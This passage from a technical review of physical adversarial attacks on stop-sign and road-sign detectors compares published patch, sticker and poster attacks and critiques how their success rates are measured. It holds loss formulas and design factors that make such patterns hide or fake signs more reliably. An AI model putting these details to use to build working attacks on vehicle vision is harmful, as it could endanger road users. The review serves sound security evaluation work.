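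Digital tests of larger patterns also indicate that coarse features survive better than fine ones. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), a study of signs marked with fluorescent ink, simulated ink circles with radii from 1 to 15 pixels. Larger circles generally succeeded more often, and the smallest had less effect on more complex models. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) favoured patch details that survive shrinking. This raised the success rate from 83.0% to 87.2% on people who appeared small in the image, but only from 96.8% to 97.0% on those who appeared large.

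Attack success sometimes changes abruptly with patch size. *TPatch* (2024) tested a patch at different sizes in the image. Its success rate rose fairly smoothly to nearly 100% at 64 by 64 pixels against a classifier, but jumped at 32 by 32 and again at 64 by 64 against the YOLO v5 detector. Near such a jump, a modest change in the detector's input size could greatly alter the measured success rate.

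### Tests on printed patterns

To measure how processing affects a printed attack, a tester has to keep the print fixed and change one later step. The clearest experiments of this kind used patterns that people wore or carried, so they show what can happen to a printed pattern but provide no correction factor for road signs.

Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, printed a repeating pattern on a shirt and filmed the wearer from 2 metres away. YOLO v2 missed the person in 89% of the roughly 200 frames, but never missed someone in a checkerboard shirt. Niederhut then shrank or compressed the frames of the patterned shirt and ran the detector again:

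| Change to the frames | Frames in which the detector missed the person |
|---|---|
| None (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) | 89% |
| Shrunk to 960 by 540 | 79% |
| Shrunk to 480 by 270 | 7% |
| JPEG quality 75% | 83% |
| JPEG quality 50% | 82% |
| JPEG quality 25% | 74% |

Resizing almost eliminated the attack's effect, while the strongest compression reduced it by 15 percentage points. The test had no checkerboard control at the smaller sizes, but this matters little for the smallest frames. The detector found the person in 93% of them, so the person can't have become hard to detect.

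The cause is less clear because the paper doesn't give the model's input size. If it was 416 pixels, a common setting for YOLO v2, even the smallest frames were wider than the input, so the detector's software would have shrunk the original frames further than Niederhut did. The attack would then have failed because of how the frames were shrunk, not because the final picture had fewer pixels. Niederhut suggests that the two programs involved may resize pictures differently. With a larger input, the smallest frames would have lost real detail.

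Niederhut also printed three published clothing patterns from screenshots of the papers. None hid the wearer in any frame. One possible reason is that the figures had been shrunk for publication, but the printing, the camera and the size of the patterns on the shirts also differed from the original tests. A failed replication is therefore more informative if the tester prints from the original file.

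The camera can matter as much as the resizing. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed the same printed patches with two cameras and four phones, taking 20 pictures of each patch with each device. A second person without a patch served as a control, and the detector's results for people without patches stayed fairly stable across devices. The patches' success rates against YOLO v5 did not:

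| Printed patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch, an attack from 2019 | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| The team's patch, built without simulated camera processing | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| The team's patch, built with it | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

With 20 pictures per cell, the gap between 10% and 20% is only two pictures, while the gap between 0% and 35% is seven and harder to explain by chance. Testing AdvPatch with only the iPhone would have shown no threat. The devices differ in their lenses and sensors as well as their processing, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole camera.

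Attackers can also exploit small differences in how cameras capture and process images, which *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) used to build attacks aimed at particular types of camera.

In this experiment, compression had the opposite effect to the one in Niederhut's. When Wei and colleagues applied JPEG compression to the photographs as a defence, the success rate of the patch built without simulated processing rose from 70.0% to 90.8%. The rate for a variant built with randomly chosen processing settings rose from 68.3% to 89.2%, while the rate for the full version fell slightly, from 95.8% to 93.3%. In the team's digital tests, the same compression barely changed the results for these patches or for clean pictures. Neither those tests nor the earlier work on faint perturbations gave reason to expect a 20-point rise for a printed patch.

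Cheng and colleagues found less variation between devices. They printed a pattern on a 72 by 50 cm sheet, close to the size of a road sign, and photographed a person holding it at distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. On average, YOLO v5 missed the person in 74% of cases with one phone, and in 68% and 72% with two others. The team had simulated the camera's blur and colour changes while building the pattern, which may explain why it worked with all three phones.

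Their study also shows that shrinking a digital picture does not accurately reproduce the effects of distance. They printed images, photographed them from 4 to 40 metres away, and compared the photographs with simulated versions. The error grew with distance from about 0.11 to 0.16 when the simulation only shrank the image, but stayed at about 0.11 when it also included haze, the camera's blur and its colour adjustments.

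Patterns built with simple shrinking had an average success rate of 22%, compared with 65% for those built with the better simulation. The rate rose to 74% when the team also reserved the coarse shapes for long distances and the fine texture for short ones. The detector receives both kinds of detail at close range, but only the coarse shapes remain far away. The two distances can require different coarse shapes, so a pattern optimised for close views may be wrong for distant ones even if it is large enough to see.

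### Motion blur and rolling shutter

A moving camera smears the picture while its shutter is open. For a sign *d* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead, the smear from driving straight on is approximately

$$b = \frac{f\,d\,v\,t}{Z^2}$$

pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the exposure time. At 50 km/h, with an exposure of a hundredth of a second and a sign 3 metres to the side, the smear is 0.5 pixels at 30 metres, 3 pixels at 12 metres and 12 pixels at 6 metres. Blur from driving straight ahead therefore mainly affects close views, whereas low resolution mainly affects distant ones.

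If turning or shaking rotates the camera by 10° per second, the smear is about 1.7 pixels at every distance, which is large compared with a sticker that spans 4 pixels at 30 metres.

Blur doesn't always protect a model from attack. *TPatch* describes a patch designed to work only in blurred pictures. In digital tests, it succeeded more than 88% of the time for every blur direction and strength tested. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) fooled a classifier with computed motion blur and no pattern on the object. Because blur alone can cause errors, a test also needs a separate drive past the clean sign at the same speed and in the same light.

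Existing drive-by tests seldom isolate blur. The near-infrared tests compared two speeds, but the change in speed also changed which views the camera captured.

Many sensors also have a rolling shutter, which records the picture line by line. This usually matters little for a printed sign. If a camera takes 20 milliseconds to record 720 lines, it records a sign 63 lines tall in less than 2 milliseconds. In the example above, the sign moves sideways by about half a pixel in that time, so it appears to lean very slightly.

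Under flickering light, different lines of an image can record different brightness. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe GhostStripe, an attack that uses LEDs to produce stripes in the camera's image that people can't see on the sign. The stripes depend on the sensor's timing, so a result from one camera is little evidence of how the attack would work on a camera with different timing.

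### Comparing two resolutions

A higher resolution can make the clean sign easier to recognise, preserve more of the attack pattern, or do both. The success rate on the altered sign alone can't separate these effects. Suppose that a tester photographs a clean and an altered sign from the same 100 positions and runs a detector at two input sizes. Suppose also that the detector never finds the altered sign where it misses the clean one:

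| Input width | Clean sign found | Altered sign found | Naive hiding rate | Controlled hiding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 416 pixels | 40 | 30 | 70% | 25% |
| 1,280 pixels | 95 | 57 | 43% | 40% |

At the smaller input size, the attack hides 10 signs that the detector would otherwise have found, compared with 38 at the larger size. The naive rate nevertheless falls from 70% to 43%, which makes the larger input look like a defence. Only the paired comparison shows that the larger input both improves detection of clean signs and makes the attack more effective.

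Camera processing creates the same problem. In digital tests, Wei and colleagues applied four settings of a simulated image signal processor. One setting raised AdvPatch's success rate from 19.7% to 38.3%, but it also raised the rate for a patch of random noise from 7.3% to 14.9%, so some of the increase was unrelated to the adversarial pattern.

The nearest real example for road signs is Lu and colleagues' comparison of the 2017 RP2 videos at two resolutions. They judged the results by eye, so the comparison can't show whether the extra pixels weakened the attack or made every stop sign easier for YOLO to find.

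## Attacks built against detectors, and how they compare

In October 2017, YOLO and Faster R-CNN still detected the stop signs that RP2 had altered to fool classifiers. By the end of December, two teams had built patterns that could make these detectors miss a printed stop sign, at least in some conditions. The teams had to deal with problems that don't arise when a person has already cropped the sign from the image.

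### Many boxes, any position and a background

For each of its 1,805 boxes, YOLO v2 outputs four numbers for the box's position and size, a confidence that it contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The software multiplies the confidence by the highest probability and compares the product with the threshold.

If a box has a confidence of 0.9 and a stop sign probability of 0.9, its score is the product of the two, 0.81. An attack can bring that score below a threshold of 0.1 by cutting either number to 0.11 or both to 0.3, and it has to get below the threshold in every box that would otherwise report the sign.

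Newer detectors predict more boxes. With a 640-pixel input, YOLO v5 uses three grids, 20, 40 and 80 cells wide, and predicts three boxes per cell, 25,200 in total. Most are far from the sign and already score close to zero, so only the boxes around the sign matter. As the car approaches, the sign moves across the image and different boxes surround it. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 3 metres to the side is 100 pixels from the centre of the image at 30 metres and 500 pixels from it at 6 metres. In a frame 1,280 pixels wide, each of YOLO v2's 19 columns covers about 67 pixels, so the sign crosses about six columns between those distances.

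In early experiments for their 2018 paper, Eykholt and colleagues found that their patterns failed when the sign moved from its original place in the picture. They think this is because a detector also uses the sign's surroundings.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of the surroundings on an altered sign. They put hiding stickers on a stop sign, filmed it from between 1 and 25 metres away, and recorded the share of frames in which the detector missed it:

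| Detector | Indoors, no pole | Indoors, with pole | Outdoors, no pole | Outdoors, with pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 100% | 92.4% | 76.6% | 53% |
| Faster R-CNN | 91.1% | 75.1% | 81% | 67% |

The attack was least effective in the setting most like a road. Testing indoors without a pole would have made the stickers look almost twice as effective against YOLO v3. However, the team's clean-sign results cover only its tests at different distances and angles. Detectors may also miss ordinary stop signs in unusual settings, which would explain some of the difference.

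### What each attack minimises

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, built their patterns from video. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. In every frame they marked the eight corners of the sign by hand, so that software could draw the pattern on the sign at the right size and slant. The computer then looked for the pattern *δ* that minimised

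$$\Phi(\delta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{b\in B_i(\delta)}\varphi(b)$$

Here *N* is the number of frames, *B*ᵢ(*δ*) is the set of boxes that Faster R-CNN proposes as stop signs in frame *i* with the pattern in place, and *φ*(*b*) is the stop sign score of box *b*. The formula averages over frames, so the pattern has to work along the whole approach to the sign.

Eykholt and colleagues kept most of RP2 for their 2018 attack on YOLO v2 but replaced the classifier's loss with

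$$J(x)=\max_{s,\,b}\;P(s,b,\text{stop sign})$$

This is the highest stop sign probability in any box *b* of any grid cell *s*. The maximum suits a hiding attack because the detector finds the sign if even one box scores above the threshold. Suppose that three boxes score 0.6, 0 and 0 with one pattern, and 0.24 each with another. The first pattern has the lower average, 0.2 against 0.24, but at a threshold of 0.25 the detector finds the sign only with the first pattern. In practice the choice may matter less, since Lu and colleagues report slightly better results from the mean score than from the maximum.

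The 2018 attack also placed and rotated the sign at random in each round of optimisation, and it penalised roughness instead of the total size of the change. The measure of roughness is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}|\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j}|+|\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j}|$$

A row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of only 1, although both rows change two pixels by the same amount. The team switched to penalizing total variation because RP2's original penalty produced speckled patterns that worked less well from farther away. This fits the evidence that resizing removes fine details first.

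Faster R-CNN labels the regions it has proposed instead of a fixed grid of boxes, and several regions of different sizes can cover the same sign. ShapeShifter, the attack by Chen and colleagues, targets the labels of all the proposed regions together:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(F(p_{r_i}),\,y^*\big)\right]+c\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2$$

In this formula *p* is a picture containing the altered sign, *r*₁ to *r*ₘ are the proposed regions, and *F* gives the label probabilities for a region. The loss *L* is low when the label is *y*\*, the one the attacker wants. The average 𝔼 is taken over random positions, rotations, sizes and backgrounds, and the last term keeps the altered sign *x*′ close to the original *x*. The step in which the detector discards overlapping regions can't be differentiated, so the team held the list of regions fixed within each round and recalculated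 it for the next.

Zhao and colleagues added a term to the loss function so that the attack changes the output of the detector's inner layers as well as its final output. They also replaced random backgrounds with pictures of roads from the web, placing the sign and its pole where a stop sign would normally stand. In video filmed head-on from 5 to 25 metres, stickers built with random backgrounds hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 31% of frames. Realistic backgrounds raised this to 53%, and adding the inner-layer term raised it to 60%, so the backgrounds contributed more than the new term.

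### One loss for each goal

The goal of an attack determines whether the detector should still find an object. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) makes this explicit by using a different loss for each of four goals. For a single box, leaving out the penalty for visible changes, the hiding and targeted losses are

$$L_{\text{hide}}=\frac{1}{1-P}\qquad\qquad L_{\text{target}}=\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{V_{y^*}}+\sum_{z\neq y^*}\frac{1}{1-V_z}$$

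*P* is the probability that the box contains an object, and *V* holds the probability of each label. A hiding attack pushes *P* down by minimizing a loss that falls from 10 at *P* = 0.9 to 1.1 at *P* = 0.1. The first term of the targeted loss pushes *P* up, because the detector can only mislabel a sign it has found.

An untargeted attack in this study also keeps *P* high, but it needs only to lower the probability of the correct label. An appearing attack starts from a blank image and raises both *P* and the probability of the chosen sign.

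A classifier has no equivalent of *P*. It always gives a label, unless its designers have added a "not a sign" label or a confidence threshold. A targeted attack on a classifier therefore has to produce the chosen label but doesn't also have to preserve a detection box. A hiding attack on a detector doesn't need to produce any particular label.

### Printed signs with and without a clean control

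Lu and colleagues made three patterns in December 2017. They built the first without any penalty for departing from a normal stop sign. The second had such a penalty, and the third had both the penalty and a large fixed number of rounds, which produced the most extreme pattern. They pasted each pattern into video frames, then printed it, stuck it on a real sign and drove past with a camera. Faster R-CNN detected the signs in these shares of frames:

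| Pattern | Altered sign, digital | Altered sign, printed | Clean sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 (1%) | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 10 of 110 (9%) | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third | 1 of 40 (3%) | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked digitally, but only the third had a clear overall effect in print. In the printed tests of the third pattern, the detector missed the altered sign in 63% of frames and the clean sign in 26%. For the second pattern, it missed the altered sign in 57% of frames and the clean sign in 52%.

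The clean sign was 20 inches wide and the altered one 30 inches, so the clean sign should have been harder to detect, which biases the comparison against the attack. The attack's effect also depended heavily on the background. In front of trees, Faster R-CNN detected the third pattern in 13 of 77 frames and the clean sign in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it detected the altered sign in 65 of 132 frames and the clean one in 80 of 128. The overall figures therefore combine a strong effect in front of trees with a weak one against the sky.

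Lu and colleagues also tried confining the pattern to one part of the sign, which worked only occasionally. They suggested that the way detectors choose their boxes is a natural defence. In the same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) showed that two stickers on a real stop sign could hide it from YOLO v2. The note included photographs and a short video but no success rates, and YOLO still detected the sign once the camera was close.

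The 2018 paper by Eykholt and colleagues supplied the rates. The team tested a full-size poster and a pair of rectangular stickers at the top and bottom of a sign. They built both against YOLO v2, then ran the videos through Faster R-CNN to test transfer. The table gives the share of frames without a detected stop sign:

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
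|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These figures show that stickers covering part of a sign can work against a detector, but they are hard to compare with each other or with later results. Faster R-CNN's higher detection threshold (80%, compared with 10% for YOLO v2) made hiding a sign easier, so the low outdoor success rates against it are good evidence that the attack transfers poorly. The 85.9% success rate indoors is less informative because there was no control with unaltered signs, and the detector might have missed many of those too. The two detectors' frame totals also differ (236 and 220 for the indoor poster, for example), even though the videos were the same.

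Filming started 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign and ended when no part of it was visible. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign is 83 pixels wide at the start, so the result covers only close views. In the last frames, when the sign was partly out of the picture, YOLO often detected it again if it had stickers, but not if it had the poster. The team attributes this to some of the poster's pattern staying in view until the end, whereas the stickers can leave the picture first. There was no clean control, so YOLO might also have missed an ordinary sign in some of those frames.

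In each of ShapeShifter's three drives, a real stop sign stood beside one altered with a different pattern. Faster R-CNN correctly detected the altered signs in only 1 of 1,217 frames but never missed the real one, which makes this the strongest control among the early attacks. The patterns were conspicuous because they changed all of the red area and left only the white lettering intact. In an indoor test with fainter versions, the targeted success rate fell from 87% to 13% for the sign meant to look like a person, and from 40% to 27% for the one meant to look like a sports ball.

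Correcting for misses of the clean sign changes little for Zhao and colleagues' stickers, which covered 20% to 25% of the sign. Between 5 and 25 metres, YOLO v3 missed the altered sign in 60% of frames head-on and 83% from 60° to the side, compared with about 2% and 9% for the clean sign. If every clean miss coincided with a miss of the altered sign, excluding those frames would lower the attack's rates to about 59% and 81%. ShapeShifter, by contrast, mostly failed at 60°, which Chen and colleagues attribute to leaving that kind of distortion out of the optimisation.

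*SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) independently reproduced ShapeShifter from its public code. The attack succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated positions, compared with 11 of 15 in the original. The paper could not reproduce the success rates that Zhao and colleagues had reported, but their code was not public, so the failure may lie in how the attack was reconstructed.

### Detectors trained on road signs

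The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) points out that most of the early attacks targeted general-purpose detectors that could recognise only one road sign, the stop sign. An attack could hide the sign or make the detector classify it as a person or a clock, but not as a speed limit sign. Chen and colleagues doubted that a safety-critical system would use a detector that also detects objects such as sports balls.

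*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* used a YOLO v5 detector trained on 50 kinds of road sign, so a targeted attack could make the detector read a 40 km/h limit as 60 km/h. When building the patterns, the team simulated camera blur, low resolution, and changes in angle and light. It made the altered signs in the same size and material as real ones, then drove towards them from 30 metres away at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day.

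The hiding attack succeeded in 96.5% of frames, the untargeted attack in 90.5%, the targeted attack in 92.9% and the appearing attack in 60.5%. Each figure is based on 525 to 824 frames. In separate tests by distance, the targeted attack weakened sharply beyond 20 metres. Raising the sign from 1.5 to 5.5 metres above the ground increased its success rate at 25 to 30 metres from 3% to 57%. A tester who used only one height could have reached opposite conclusions about long-range targeted attacks, depending on the height chosen.

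The study counts a hiding success when the clean sign scores above 25% and the altered sign scores below it, then divides the successes by the total number of frames. For targeted and untargeted attacks, it divides only by the frames in which the detector read the clean sign correctly. Frames in which the detector misses the clean sign therefore lower the hiding rate but are left out of the other two. This method also requires a clean result for every frame, which on a road has to come from a separate drive past the unaltered sign.

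### Transfer between detectors

When an attack transfers well, a tester can learn something about a car's detector from tests on a public one. Results from the ShapeShifter test show how unreliable this can be. Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photographs of the "person" sign through seven other detectors and counted those in which a detector still reported a stop sign:

| Detector | Photographs with a stop sign detected |
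|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet v2 | 1 of 15 |
| SSD, MobileNet v2 | 2 of 15 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 4 of 15 |
| SSD, Inception v2 | 11 of 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 13 of 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 14 of 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15 of 15 |

The second name in each row is the network that extracts features from the picture. Four of the seven detectors are versions of Faster R-CNN, but they range from almost never detecting the sign to detecting it every time, so "tested on Faster R-CNN" doesn't describe the target well enough.

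Zhao and colleagues had more success with patterns built against Faster R-CNN, which hid the sign from four other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames. Their hiding patterns built against YOLO v3 transferred much less well, mostly succeeding in under 20% of outdoor frames. Mask R-CNN missed a real sign with YOLO v3 stickers in only 9% of outdoor frames, but the team's appearing patterns made it report a false sign in 56.2%, so a single success rate could not describe its robustness to both attacks. The team suggests that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes a real one hard to hide and a false one easy to create.

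The attacks in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* depended on the goal even more. The team showed the signs built against YOLO v5 to four other detectors trained on the same data, head-on from within 30 metres:

| Goal | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the sign | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Cause any wrong label | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
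| Cause a chosen wrong label | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Make a sign appear | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |

The team's explanation is that hiding a sign or causing any wrong label only requires removing features, while the other two goals require imitating a particular sign. Different detectors may rely on different features of that sign, so an imitation that works on one can fail on another. The team also notes that RetinaNet and CenterNet detected small signs poorly, which would affect all the results from the farther half of the approach.

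### Text-to-image posters and newer detectors

The 2025 attack DiffSign, described in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, approaches the imitation problem differently. Instead of adjusting individual pixels, it steers a model that generates images from written descriptions. The result might be a sign-like poster with a ghost painted on it. The loss has one term for matching the description and another for the detector:

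$$L_d=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b=1}^{k}\big(\max(0,\;\tau-s_b)\big)^2$$

Here *s* is the score of the desired sign in each of the *k* boxes that best overlap the poster, and *τ* is the detector's threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a box scoring 0.1 adds 0.16 to the sum, a box scoring 0.4 adds 0.01, and a box above the threshold adds nothing. Without this term, the false stop sign succeeded in 0.9% of digital tests, compared with 82.2% for the standard version. Removing the step that selects the *k* boxes cut the rate to 19.2%, because the optimisation then created signs in the background instead of on the poster.

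The team built the stop sign poster against YOLO v5. On a sunny day, with the poster viewed head-on from within 30 metres, YOLO v5 reported a stop sign in 92% of frames. YOLO v11, a much newer model, did so in 81% of frames overall, with a rate of 100% within 10 metres but 41% between 20 and 25 metres. The overall rate was 98% for Mask R-CNN and about as high for DETR, a transformer-based model.

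To compare attacks, the team put DiffSign and an appearing pattern supplied by Zhao and colleagues through the same simulation:

| Attack | YOLO v3 | YOLO v5 | YOLO v11 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, built against YOLO v3 | 98.6% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| DiffSign, built against YOLO v5 | 92.8% | 82.2% | 84.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 42.0% |

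Both attacks faced the same backgrounds, sizes and rotations, so this comparison is much fairer than one between results from two papers. The results still depend on the simulation. Zhao and colleagues measured 56.2% on Mask R-CNN outdoors, against 6.7% in the simulation. Differences in the models' training, the size of the pattern in the picture and the surroundings could all have contributed to the gap.

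DiffSign may transfer well because its posters keep features of a real sign, such as its colour or outline, that every detector has learned to use, though the study describes the reason as poorly understood. However, if a poster looks enough like a stop sign, a detector that reports one is hardly making an error. The team therefore asked 121 people whether they saw a real stop sign. For DiffSign, 21% said yes, compared with 90% for a genuine sign and 68% for an older text-to-image attack that included the word "STOP". An appearing attack has no clean sign to serve as a control, so asking people is a useful check that the detector is wrong rather than the test.

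Evidence on whether newer detectors resist attacks better is mixed. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), which attacked traffic light detectors, found YOLOv7 slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8 and attributes the difference to the newer model's training methods. But in road tests, the attack in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* hid signs in about 80% or more of frames from a YOLOv8 model trained only on stop signs and European speed limits. In the REAP benchmark, the transformer detector DINO resisted smaller patches better than Faster R-CNN did, but not larger ones.

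### Which comparisons are fair

The next table compares one result from RP2, the main attack on classifiers, with results from the attacks on detectors. Each success rate was measured on the model the attack was built against.

| Attack | Goal | Altered area | Views used to build it | Test | Success rate | Effect on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 abstract stickers | Chosen label | Part of the sign | Real photographs, random crops, changes of light | Drive-by from 76 m, hand crops | 84.8% | Two detectors still found the sign |
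| Lu and colleagues, third pattern | Hide | Whole sign | 60 frames from 12 videos | Drive-by, whole frames | 63%, clean sign missed in 26% | YOLO missed it in 50% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 stickers | Hide | About 20–25% | Random positions and rotations | Outdoor video from 9 m | 63.5%, no clean control | Faster R-CNN missed it in 18.9% |
| ShapeShifter, "person" sign | Chosen label | All of the red area | Random positions, rotations, sizes and backgrounds | Drive-by from 61 m | 47% | Hidden in 0 to 14 of 15 photographs |
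| Zhao and colleagues, YOLO v3 stickers | Hide | 20–25% | Sizes, angles and light on realistic roads | Outdoor video, 5–25 m, head-on | 60%, clean sign missed in 2% | Mostly under 20% outdoors |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | Hide | Manufactured replacement sign | Angles, light, blur and resolution | Drive-by from 30 m | 96.5% | 71–98% |
| DiffSign stop sign | Appear | Separate 60 cm poster | Changes of angle on real backgrounds | Outdoor video, 0–30 m, head-on | 92% | 64–100% |

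Comparing these attacks by success rate alone would be misleading. RP2 succeeded 84.8% of the time and the 2018 stickers 63.5%, but the 21-point difference doesn't measure how much harder it is to fool a detector than a classifier. Largely the same team made both attacks, using similar-looking stickers, but the tests differed. RP2's rate is the share of hand-cropped pictures classified as the sign the attacker chose, while the 2018 rate is the share of whole scenes in which the detector missed the sign. RP2's drive also started 76 metres from the sign, and the 2018 video started at 9 metres.

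The targeted success rate in the ShapeShifter drive depends heavily on whether frames without a detection are counted. The rate is 47% over all frames, but the detector found nothing at the altered sign in more than half of them. Leaving those frames out, as Sitawarin and colleagues did in their road test, would raise the rate to 190 out of 191, or 99.5%.

The stationary tests allow a better comparison, because Chen and colleagues copied the 15 distances and angles in the RP2 paper and both teams tested posters meant to produce a chosen label. RP2's poster succeeded against its classifier from all 15 positions. ShapeShifter's conspicuous posters succeeded from 13 positions for "person" and 6 for "sports ball", and its fainter ones from 2 and 4. These results support the view that making a detector output a chosen label is harder than making a classifier do so, and takes a more visible change.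 But RP2's chosen label was a speed limit sign, which is more like a stop sign than a person is, so the choice of label may explain part of the difference.

Few studies have tested attacks built against classifiers and attacks built against detectors on the same set of signs. Lu and colleagues came closest with their A4 printouts of July 2017, running the same YOLO detector on patterns built against a classifier and patterns built against YOLO itself. The strongest pattern at half a metre was built against the detector, and the strongest at 1.5 metres was built against the classifier. However, the samples were small, and each pattern was built for a single view. *SLAP* tested classifiers and detectors on the same stop sign, but used a separate projected pattern for each model.

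A fair test would show one classifier-built sign and one detector-built sign, with equal altered areas, to both kinds of model from the same positions. Lu and colleagues did half of this experiment when they ran RP2's signs through detectors. The studies compared here did not do the other half, which is to give a classifier cropped pictures of a detector-built sign. If such a sign fooled the classifier too, the detector-built attack would be the stronger one. If the classifier read it correctly, success against either kind of model would be a poor guide to success against the other.

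## Which video frames are counted

The success rate of a drive-by test is an average over the frames the tester counts, so it depends on where filming starts and stops, how fast the car moves, and how many frames the tester skips.

### Where filming starts and stops

In their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues printed three hiding attacks on stop signs and filmed each outdoors for the detector it was built against. They reproduced the YOLO v2 attack from the 2018 work of Eykholt and colleagues, the YOLO v3 attack from Zhao and colleagues, and the YOLO v5 attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. The detectors missed the sign in these shares of frames:

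| Distance | YOLO v2 attack | YOLO v3 attack | YOLO v5 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

The YOLO v5 attack would have beaten the YOLO v2 attack by 73% to 26% if filming had started at 10 metres, but it would have lost by 72% to 35% if filming had started at 30 metres and stopped at 10.

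Some hiding attacks work better at long range, and others work better up close. Zhao and colleagues' stickers had an average success rate of 89% between 20 and 25 metres and 70% between 10 and 15 metres. In *AdROD* (2026), a study of a defence for object detectors, the undefended YOLO detector kept finding patched stop signs at long range. It began to miss them only when the car came closer, and still detected them occasionally. The team added those patches digitally, so printing and lighting may explain part of the difference.

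Some testers also report the success rate for the best part of a video. Zhao and colleagues gave the highest rate in any 100 consecutive frames filmed from more than 10 metres away. For most of their sticker styles, YOLO v3 missed the outdoor sign in more than 50% of all frames and in at least 93% of the best 100. They chose 100 frames because that is 3.3 seconds of video, which might be long enough to mislead a car. However, the camera took roughly 600 to 960 frames to travel about 24 metres outdoors, so it moved at walking pace or slower. In 100 frames it covered only 2.5 to 4 metres, which a car at 25 mph crosses in less than 0.4 seconds.

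### How fast the car moves

Let *p*(*Z*) be the share of frames at distance *Z* in which the attack works, and *v*(*Z*) the car's speed there. The success rate over the whole video is then

$$\text{rate}=\frac{\int p(Z)\,/\,v(Z)\;dZ}{\int 1\,/\,v(Z)\;dZ}$$

where both integrals cover the filmed stretch of road. A slow car gives the camera time to take more frames per metre, so the places where it drives slowly count for more. At a constant speed, *v* cancels out, and driving faster only reduces the number of frames.

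Suppose instead that the car brakes steadily from 30 metres and stops at the sign. The share of frames within a distance *Z* is then the square root of *Z*/30, so half of all frames come from the last 7.5 metres. With the band figures above and the same two signs, braking would lower the YOLO v2 attack's average from 57% to 47% and raise the YOLO v5 attack's from 47% to 59%, reversing their order.

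In Eykholt and colleagues' 2017 drive-by test, the car's speed varied between 0 and 20 mph. The paper doesn't give the speed at each distance, so we can't tell which part of the road contributed most to the result.

Zhao and colleagues compared drives at about 6 and 30 km/h. At the higher speed, the hiding attack's success rate changed little, from 75% to 72% on a straight road and from 64% to 60% at a crossroad. The appearing attack's success rate on the straight road rose from 63% to 76%. At 30 frames per second, the faster drive gives only about 90 frames over 25 metres, so the 13-point rise amounts to about 12 frames.

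### The interval between frames

In their 2017 drive-by test, Eykholt and colleagues sampled every tenth video frame. They also tried every fifteenth and saw no significant change in the success rate. They called the effect of the sampling interval an open question.

The paper's comparison of the two sampling intervals was probably too small to reveal a moderate effect. The paper doesn't give the number of frames, but at least 33 are needed to produce its 84.8% rate. If there were 33 frames at the shorter interval, there would be about 22 at the longer one, where a single frame would change the rate by about 4.5 percentage points.

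If the tester keeps every *j*-th frame from a camera that records *r* frames per second, the car moves

$$\Delta Z=\frac{j\,v}{r}$$

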